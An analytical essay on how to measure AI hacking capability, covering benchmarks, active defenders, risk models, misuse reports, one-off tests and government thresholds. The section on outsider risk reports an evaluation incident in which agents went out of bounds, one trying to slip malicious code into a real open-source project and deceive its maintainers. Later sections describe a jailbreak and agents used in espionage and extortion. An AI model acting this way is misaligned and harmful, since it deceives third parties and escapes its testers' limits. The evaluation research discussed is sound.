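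Irregular's results also suggest that evasion is improving more slowly than other hacking skills. On the Atomic challenges, GPT-6 Astra barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, but it averaged 100 percent both in simulated network attacks, where Sol averaged 94, and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where Sol averaged 85. This compares only two models on a small set of challenges. But if the pattern holds, tests without defenders will increasingly overstate new models' chances against well-guarded networks.

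RAND proposes putting active defenders in the tests, though it acknowledges that this is much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Using human defenders would also lose some of the benefits of standardisation. A human team learns from each attack, so the second agent would face better-prepared opponents than the first, and another laboratory with a different team would get different scores. An automated defender could respond the same way every time, which would make the test repeatable, but the scores would show how well agents can beat that particular defender and might not carry over to others.

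Testers could reduce the problem by recording when an agent sets off each alarm. A range like Zero Energy already runs protective software. If AISI published how long each agent went before its first serious alert, readers could judge how much a security team would have changed the outcome, and AISI wouldn't have to employ one for every run.

### When realism puts outsiders at risk

More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. In AISI's July 2026 incident, agents had open access to the internet because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI had also disabled the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. Both choices were common among evaluators. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

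AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten affected runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm, but it wrote that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

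Going by the numbers, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave, because the runs weren't independent and some prompts were misconfigured. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary with models trained to behave well. But some agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

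The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, through general monitoring of data leaving the institute's systems, and contained it within about an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the promised changes to internet access, monitoring and test design, and could resume most of its evaluation work.

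Lin and colleagues had been more cautious from the start, because their target was a working network. A researcher watched every agent in real time and could end the session at any point, while the university's IT staff also monitored the network. No agent went out of bounds. Constant human supervision is practical for a handful of agents but would be very expensive for 122 runs that can each last hours or days. AISI therefore needs monitoring that can flag or block an action automatically.

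Tighter internet controls probably won't make most tests much less realistic. An agent mainly needs the internet to download tools and read documentation, and testers can limit access to selected sites. AISI already did this in its other evaluations. Tests of attacks that involve deceiving people or tampering with software that others rely on lose more realism, since no responsible tester can let an agent try these attacks on real outsiders.

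For those, AISI has turned to simulation. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These simulations can't hurt anyone, but a model might behave differently if it recognises that the people and projects aren't real. The July incident doesn't show whether models do this, because AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

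## Does success in tests turn into real attacks?

Suppose testers built an exact copy of a company's network, defenders included, and a model broke into it. The testers would know that the model could attack such a company, but not how many people would use it that way or how much damage those people would do. Making the targets more realistic therefore doesn't resolve the sceptics' second objection, that ability is only one part of risk.

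Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, set out this objection in detail. Both worked at Cisco, which sells networking and security products. They complained that many benchmark papers, including those on Cybench and 3CB, presented solved tasks as direct evidence of risk.

### Hazard, frequency and consequence

Risk analysts usually identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. Lukošiūtė and Swanda define the hazard as a specific way of misusing a model, such as having it research victims or look for flaws in code.

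A benchmark covers only part of the risk from AI hacking. Its designers choose a hazard when they choose the tasks, and the score helps estimate how often attacks will happen, since attackers won't keep using a tool that usually fails. But how often they happen also depends on whether attackers want the tool, and the score doesn't measure the consequences of an attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, needs little skill, or gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. The consequences depend on who adopts it and what they want, and will be worse if the tool allows a kind of attack that defenders haven't prepared for or brings in people who couldn't have attacked anyone before.

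Some test reports now include figures that help with these questions, such as the cost of each run on AISI's Zero Energy range. But predicting whether attackers would switch to an AI tool also requires knowing what their current methods cost, which most tests leave out.

### Two abilities that attackers hardly used

Lukošiūtė and Swanda give two examples of abilities that worried researchers more than they interested attackers. One is writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. ChatGPT could write fluent ones when it came out in November 2022, but the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing complaints in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. Its count stayed roughly level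 after that.

If losing free domain names reduced phishing so sharply, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited it. Phishers may not want fluent emails. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how persuasively a model writes measures the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow for a more ordinary explanation, that attackers were slow to adopt the new tools.

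*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer count from the same group of 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. But that comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so much of the growth may have nothing to do with AI.

Counting attacks also misses any change in how well they work. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fully automated system got 54 percent of recipients to click a link. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12 percent to click. AI could therefore make phishing more harmful without making it more common.

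The other example is adversarial images, which are altered by calculation so that an image-recognition system misreads them. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote, a 2013 paper on the subject had more than 18,000 citations, but they knew of no documented case of a malicious actor using such images to do harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something much simpler, like wearing a mask.

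This is a good warning about how researchers choose topics, but it is weak evidence about whether hacking agents will be used in real attacks. Fooling an image-recognition system is profitable only when the system protects something valuable. Criminals already make a lot of money by breaking into networks, so they would profit from an agent that simply did the same work more cheaply.

### A case study of chat assistants

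Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrated their method with the case of attackers who ask an ordinary chatbot for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 requests based on techniques in ATT&CK. Each had a version that made the malicious purpose plain and a neutral version with more technical detail. Software marked an answer as correct if it contained certain strings or, for some requests, if the script it supplied worked in a container. The researchers ran every test five times.

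| Model | Complied, purpose plain | Complied, neutral wording | Correct, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

"Complied" means only the model did not refuse. The same models complied between 8 and 34 percent of the time on 40 much blunter requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals can't prevent this kind of misuse, because a legitimate administrator might ask many of the same questions.

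Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, even though the models helped with about nine requests in ten and were correct about half the time. They judged that a chatbot makes attackers a little faster and helps them learn known techniques, but doesn't save them much money, let them attack many more targets, or help them evade defences. It would appeal to many kinds of attacker, including state-backed groups, but complete novices couldn't carry out a whole attack with it.

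The rating is a judgement, and the case study doesn't test most of it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend comparing AI with the tools attackers already have and working out the economics, but did neither in the case study. None of their 100 requests involved getting into a network or moving between machines. But RAND's later finding that chatbots made no significant difference to people's CTF results supports the rating.

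Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view of agents has held up much less well. In 2025, they wrote that agents often required custom scaffolding and "immense skill to build", and warned that attackers might adopt agents more widely if this changed. It soon did, as RAND's results with an off-the-shelf coding agent showed. By their own criteria, such an agent should attract attackers, because it is cheap, needs little skill, and lets them run many copies at once. It is much less certain whether it helps them evade defences, because few tests measure that.

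### Asking experts to translate a score

One way to turn a benchmark score into a probability of harm is to ask experts to estimate it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in a two-hour online workshop, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They described a criminal gang attacking a large American company and asked only about the step in which the gang creates and deploys malicious software. Professional forecasters had already estimated that the gang would have a 25 percent chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

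The experts then looked at five Cybench puzzles with first-solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the gang's chance of success, assuming that puzzle was the hardest one the gang's model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups, and revise the estimate.

Overall, the experts thought that the models of the time would raise the gang's chance from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. A model that had saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. The revised estimates for four of the puzzles show how far the groups disagreed:

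| First-solve time of hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Group A and Group B disagreed about what the same scores meant. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while developing real malware means handling many connected ones, and that few people know how to get good results from a model.

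More scores of the same kind wouldn't have resolved this, so the paper's remark that "building more CTFs won't help" seems right for estimating risk. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring directly how much AI helps people with realistic tasks, combining tests that have different weaknesses, and studying why experts disagree.

The estimates themselves rest on very few people. Nine experts attended, two left halfway through, and the organisers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. That left three people in Group A and two in Group B for the harder puzzles. (Lukošiūtė and Swanda both took part. The organisers put colleagues in different groups, so the two presumably heard opposite arguments.)

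Talking within the groups may also have made each side look more united than it was. On the easiest puzzle, one member of Group B lowered their estimate from 75 percent to 30 percent after the discussion. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants said this tempted them to raise their estimate with each puzzle.

Models have since saturated Cybench, so the 40 to 65 percent range should now apply. But this is hard to check because gangs don't publish their failures.

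### From one step to a whole attack

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers modelled nine complete attack scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Scores on Cybench and BountyBench can change the estimate of any of these four factors.

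Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success, and their disagreement about these quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. For the other scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to play five invented experts, and one human checked its answers for anything implausible.

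The team also tried the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and this gap is large enough to justify that advice.

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend a similar approach for deciding when a model has become too dangerous. They object that AI companies' safety policies rely on fixed cut-offs and undefined words such as "meaningful". They would replace these with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows wherever one variable influences another. Each variable has a set of probabilities, and software recalculates them throughout the network when new evidence arrives. In their phishing example, the chance that an employee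 opens a malicious message depends on variables such as how well the model writes and how good the company's email filter is.

An example with mostly invented numbers shows how a benchmark score would affect such a network. Suppose a gang has a 25 percent chance of producing working malware without useful AI, as in the workshop, and a 60 percent chance with it. Analysts think a new model has a 30 percent chance of being useful to the gang. The gang's overall chance of success is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 25, or 35.5 percent.

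Now the model gets a high score on a hacking benchmark. Suppose that 90 percent of useful models would score that high, but so would 40 percent of useless ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is useful becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.49

and the gang's chance of success rises to 42 percent. But if 80 percent of useless models would also score that high, the chance that the model is useful rises only from 30 to 33 percent, and the gang's chance of success barely changes, at 36 percent. In effect, the two groups in the workshop disagreed about how many useless models would get a high score.

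The other variables can easily matter more than the score. If nothing else changes, raising the score from 35.5 to 42 percent increases the expected damage by about a fifth. Doubling the number of gangs would double the expected damage, and no hacking benchmark measures that number.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities a network needs. Data on attacks that used AI is scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Somebody would also have to keep revising the network as attackers and defenders changed their methods. For now, its best use is probably to make people write down their assumptions, so that others can see which ones they disagree with.

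### What attackers have done with AI

Recorded cases of misuse test both the benchmarks and the sceptics' claims more directly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a large espionage campaign against government agencies, technology companies and other targets. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including finding vulnerabilities, moving through networks and taking data, with little human oversight.

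That figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how many targets the group got into or how far it would have got without AI. But the case is strong evidence that a serious attacker found an agent worth using for most stages of an attack.

Jackson and colleagues describe another case from 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in one month and extort money from them. The agent scanned for weak points, broke into networks, stole passwords and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded as much as $500,000. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had argued that chatbots didn't enable novices to carry out whole attacks. The case doesn't disprove this, because the attacker used an agent, but it does show how quickly their reassurance became outdated.

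The most detailed recent evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, lists some of the main cases. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed exploits, and breaches by people linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data.

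Otto's headline is somewhat stronger than these cases support. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel operations, not typical ones. The cases are good evidence that small groups can do serious harm with AI, but they can't show how common this is or how often such groups fail.

Anthropic also writes that attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources throughout an attack are a greater risk than AI's ability to develop exploits, which many commentators focus on. If so, the largest benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitGym, test the less important part, because they contain only software flaws.

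All the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission). Attackers did not use the Fable or Mythos models, which are Anthropic's best at hacking, in any of the attacks. Using hacking scores to predict which of the company's models attackers would misuse most would therefore have given the wrong answer.

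Several things could explain this. Fable has strict safeguards, Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, and both models were new during the period. Attackers may also have used them without Anthropic noticing. The first two explanations fit the sceptics' argument well, because safeguards and restricted access can make a more able model less of a risk than a weaker one that is easier to misuse.

All these cases come from one company's accounts of its own products, and outsiders can't check most of the details, but other organisations report the same general trend. Jackson and colleagues note that Google's analysts found attackers making only limited use of generative AI in 2023. By January 2025, the analysts had seen state-backed groups using Google's Gemini models for tasks such as researching vulnerabilities, writing scripts and avoiding detection. The FBI, Europol and the EU's cybersecurity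 agency have also warned of criminals using AI for malware and fraud.

### Had the benchmarks given any warning?

Scores on tests of parts of an attack had been rising steeply before Anthropic's November 2025 report. Murray and colleagues report Cybench scores of 12.5 percent for GPT-4o in May 2024, about 20 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. These scores, like the high exploitation scores on BountyBench, gave good reason to expect that attackers would soon find agents useful.

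The scores did not indicate when real attacks would happen. Jackson and colleagues date the extortion campaign to early 2025, when leading models solved only about a fifth of Cybench. Success in tests of whole attacks lagged even further behind real attacks. No model completed AISI's range The Last Ones until April 2026, five months after Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work.

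One reason is that real attackers can help an agent when it gets stuck, while AISI's agents had to complete every step alone. Attackers can also choose easy targets. The extortionist's agent scanned thousands of the entry points companies provide for remote workers, and it needed only a few to be weak. An agent that can get into 1 percent of networks would probably fail a test built around one network, but it would get into about 17 out of 1,700.

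The risk models did no better in this respect. For espionage by the most capable states, the simulated experts thought that the AI of October 2025 would hinder the attackers, and the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the original estimates. The group in Anthropic's report may not belong in the top category, and its use of AI doesn't prove that the AI helped. But the group left most of its work to AI, which a skilled group would be unlikely to do if the AI hindered it.

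Lukošiūtė and Swanda considered the counterargument that researchers should test many abilities because nobody can predict which ones will become dangerous. They accepted that any risk framework will miss things, but replied that researchers have limited time and must set priorities.

Later events support the counterargument, at least for agents. If researchers in 2024 had tested only what attackers were already doing, they would have focused on chatbots and known little about how quickly agents were improving. But those events also support the main objection, because knowing that agents were improving was not enough to predict who would use them, how, or against whom.

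### Why scores can also understate risk

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that test scores can also understate the danger, although much of the sceptics' case suggests that they exaggerate it. Most evaluations test a fixed agent, while a real attacker can spend more on computing and adapt the agent to the job. Hacking suits this approach because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and the possible profits can justify a large outlay. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also note in passing that a benchmark's scaffold is only one of many that an attacker might use.

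Wei and colleagues improved an agent's success rate on InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school puzzles, by more than 40 percent with a small computing budget and no outside help. The gain is relative, so a 40 percent improvement would take an agent from 50 percent to 70 percent, not to 90.

This result comes from one mid-sized open-weight model on easy puzzles, and a model that already solves nearly everything couldn't gain as much. But the argument applies most strongly to open-weight models, which anyone can modify and which are only months behind the leading private ones. Testing such a model on its release day measures only what it can do before anyone has adapted it.

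Extra effort helps much more with some kinds of attack than with others. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets where earlier attempts have lasting effects. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A live network may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so an attacker might get only one real attempt, though they can practise elsewhere first.

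Scores are most likely to be too low for work that attackers can do in private, such as building an exploit for software they have a copy of. ExploitGym, for example, gives an agent two hours to build each exploit, while an attacker with a copy of the software can keep an agent working on it for weeks. Because most tests don't include an alert security team, scores are most likely to be too high for attacks on a live network that has one. These errors affect different stages of an attack, so they don't cancel out.

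## When is a one-off test the better tool?

A benchmark can only contain tasks that somebody thought of in advance. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the US government in the summer of 2026 about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

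Hacking benchmarks could hardly have revealed this, because nobody can write a puzzle around an unknown weakness. Cybench's cryptography puzzles, for example, all have known solutions. One real weakness is also reason enough to start replacing the encryption, however many attempts failed before someone found it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, therefore didn't need a success rate before it issued a public warning and guidelines for companies. The administration also asked the AI companies to pause this work.

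Models also surprise testers in smaller ways. In one of Irregular's tests on physical phones, a model combined several flaws into a new kind of attack and reached private information. In another, where the only way into the phone was an incoming text message, a model tried to use the message to activate the voice assistant. Irregular saw this because FrontierCyber, like one-off tests, sets the goal and lets the model choose how to reach it.

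Experts who work directly with a model have even more freedom. If the model tries something odd, they can investigate, give the model a missing tool or switch to another target. A benchmark can't allow this because its scores would no longer be comparable.

### What one success proves

One verified break-in proves that a model can break in, at least with the tools and help it had. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. By the Wilson formula, ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28 percent, and a hundred with a rate of nearly 4 percent. A single success in a one-off test can therefore establish that a model has an ability even if its benchmark score is zero.

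Testers have to count a model's failures to measure how often it succeeds, but people who hunt for flaws in real software usually announce only the flaws they find. For example, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that Aardvark, its tool for finding security flaws, had already found critical vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that the tool can find them, but we can't tell from the statement alone how many programs it searched.

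Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a serious flaw in any given program. A team that tries it on 100 programs has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one flaw. The chance rises to 63 percent with 1,000 programs and to over 99 percent with 5,000. The team with the biggest budget will probably have a discovery to announce and the others may not, even though they all used the same model. If a company reports five discoveries one year and 15 the next, its model may have improved, or the company may have searched three times as many programs.

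Irregular argues that one-off discoveries of software flaws can't replace systematic measurement. The results depend on which system the testers chose, when they looked, what tools they used, who operated the model, and luck. This makes them hard to reproduce, hard to compare across models, and weak evidence of change over time. Irregular adds that finding a flaw doesn't show that an attack is possible, since the faulty code may not run in a normal installation or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

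This argument is sound, although Irregular has an interest in it because it built FrontierCyber as the alternative. Irregular also concedes that real discoveries are "strong evidence of capability". A one-off test can be enough to show that a model is able to do something, but claims about how often the model succeeds, or whether it is better than its predecessor, need repeated trials under fixed conditions.

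Even a claim that a model has an ability needs some care, because an expert may have done the difficult part. VandeHei doesn't say how much of the encryption work the models did and how much the companies' mathematicians did. A discovery is much stronger evidence about a model's ability if the testers publish what they told the model along the way.

### A demonstration without a comparison

A demonstration can also be genuine but show nothing new. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company believed the reason was that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5.

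Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too without any bypass. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

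Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its side. But the company had some outside support. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, dozens of security experts signed an open letter saying that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

If Anthropic's account is right, the demonstration proved that someone could get past a safeguard, but not that this gave attackers anything they lacked. Giving the same code to a few other public models would have been an easy way to check. There was also no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), one person familiar with the dispute said such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

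When Fable 5 returned around the start of July, Anthropic said it was creating a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Axios reports that the benchmark will focus on what a jailbreak lets someone do, rather than only on whether one is possible.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Companies also use test results to decide what protections a model needs. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits of every severity for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

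An average score can't show whether a model meets this definition. A model that solves 90 percent of a set of planted flaws may never have been tested on a hardened system. Another might fail 19 times out of 20 and still qualify if its one success was a complete attack of a new kind. But one zero-day wouldn't be enough, because the definition requires "many" systems, without saying how many.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended automatic monitoring to all the model's work as an agent.

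"Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than proof, and it suits a decision about temporary precautions. Although OpenAI would lose some time if it was wrong, waiting for proof would have meant running a dangerous model without enough protection if the model was as capable as it feared.

By the release on 3 September, OpenAI was no longer hedging, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach Critical, able to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" given the right tools and access. The outside evidence is mixed, since Astra got through AISI's hardened network but not Irregular's fully hardened targets. Experts still have to judge which systems count as hardened and how many a model must breach to reach Critical, so two careful teams could reach different verdicts from the same runs.

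### Meta's comparison with other models

In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's safety and security teams used benchmarks to compare Code World Model, a fairly small open-weight model for programming, with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, three open-weight models that anyone could already download. Meta's policy, like OpenAI's, describes dangers in terms of real systems: the automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice, and the automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. The teams did not test the model against either kind of target.

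| Test | Code World Model | The three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking (WMDP) | 63.6% | 61.4–70.5% |
| Cybench puzzles solved in at least one of ten attempts | 25% | 17.5–27.5% |
| Practice machines fully taken over | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 41.9–54.2% |
| Private exploit-building challenges solved | 1 of 12 | 1 or 2 of 12 |

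Meta concluded that the model was comparable to or weaker than the others, rated its risk "moderate" and released it. Comparing the models suited this decision, because a model that is no better at hacking than the free alternatives gives attackers little reason to switch. Reassuringly, the model also took over none of the practice machines, even though Meta told it what kinds of flaw they had and gave it the answer to any step it failed.

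The evidence for "comparable" is weaker than it appears in the table. One success in 12 is compatible with a true rate between about 1.5 and 35 percent, so the exploit-building test could easily miss a large difference between models. Meta also acknowledges that it gave the agents only basic tools, did not test them in a realistic company network, and did not retrain the model to remove its safety training. Meta could usefully have added a one-off test in which a few experts spent a week trying to adapt the model, as attackers could after its release.

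The method also has a weakness that will grow as other developers release stronger open-weight models and raise the standard of comparison. A model could eventually do what Meta's policy warns about and still be rated "moderate" because it only matches its competitors. That rating would be correct about the *added* risk but misleading about what the model can do.

The report draws too broad a conclusion when it takes the low Cybench scores as a sign of the limits of "frontier LLMs". That may have been fair for these four models, but by the time the report came out in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had already solved every Cybench puzzle it was given.

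### Washington's classified benchmark

The US government planned to base decisions on a standardised test. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

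The plan was out of date within ten days, when the government imposed the controls on Anthropic's models. Later in June it pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved partners, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Paul Lekas, whose trade association represents leading AI companies, objected to releases that depended on "an ad hoc process and a one-off license". Axios reported in July that the leading laboratories were also objecting to the testing itself, which it described as largely ad hoc. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more positive in public and called the talks over GPT-5.6 "very productive".

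On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents. The official's statement did not mention the benchmark, and both the benchmarking process and the threshold are classified, so the public can't tell how well they work or how much they influence decisions. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for details of the framework on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

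VandeHei reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government is making the kind of decision it wanted a benchmark for, but outsiders don't know whether it is using one.

A reasonable argument for keeping the tasks secret is that companies could try to "game" any benchmark that regulators use, as the entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside check. It proposes having government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory run the assessments instead. These centres already do classified work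 and don't depend on AI companies for money.

That proposal seems right, because a classified benchmark needs some substitute for the outside scrutiny that exposed CVE-Bench's scoring faults. A benchmark would also resolve only one of the two parts of the laboratories' complaint, because the NSA could test every model in the same way and the government could still decide case by case what to do about the scores.

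### Dividing the work

Benchmarks should come first, as in the tiered testing that Mougan and colleagues propose, and should be run on every new model and a few older ones for comparison. The models that then deserve weeks of expert attention are those that have saturated the tasks and those whose logs contain near misses or unexpected solutions.

In a one-off test, experts can work without a script on realistic targets they have permission to attack. They should record how many targets they tried, what each attempt cost, where the model failed and every hint they gave it. These records give a rough success rate and help readers distinguish the model's work from the experts', though they don't make the exercise a benchmark.

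If the experts find something alarming, they should repeat the attempt with older and publicly available models before the flaw becomes public. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, the experts can give the benchmark's designers a frozen copy of the vulnerable version, the logs and a way to check success automatically. Heelan came close to this by publishing the code and data from his QuickJS test. A benchmark task built from such material can still test whether a model can exploit the flaw, but no longer whether it can find it. The designers can also plant similar flaws in new software to see whether the ability extends beyond the original case.

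When a government must decide urgently, a single verified demonstration of a model's hacking ability can justify a short pause or tighter access while testers try the same task on models already on sale. The government should then decide whether to keep the restrictions based on how much more the restricted model can do than the others, and how reliably.
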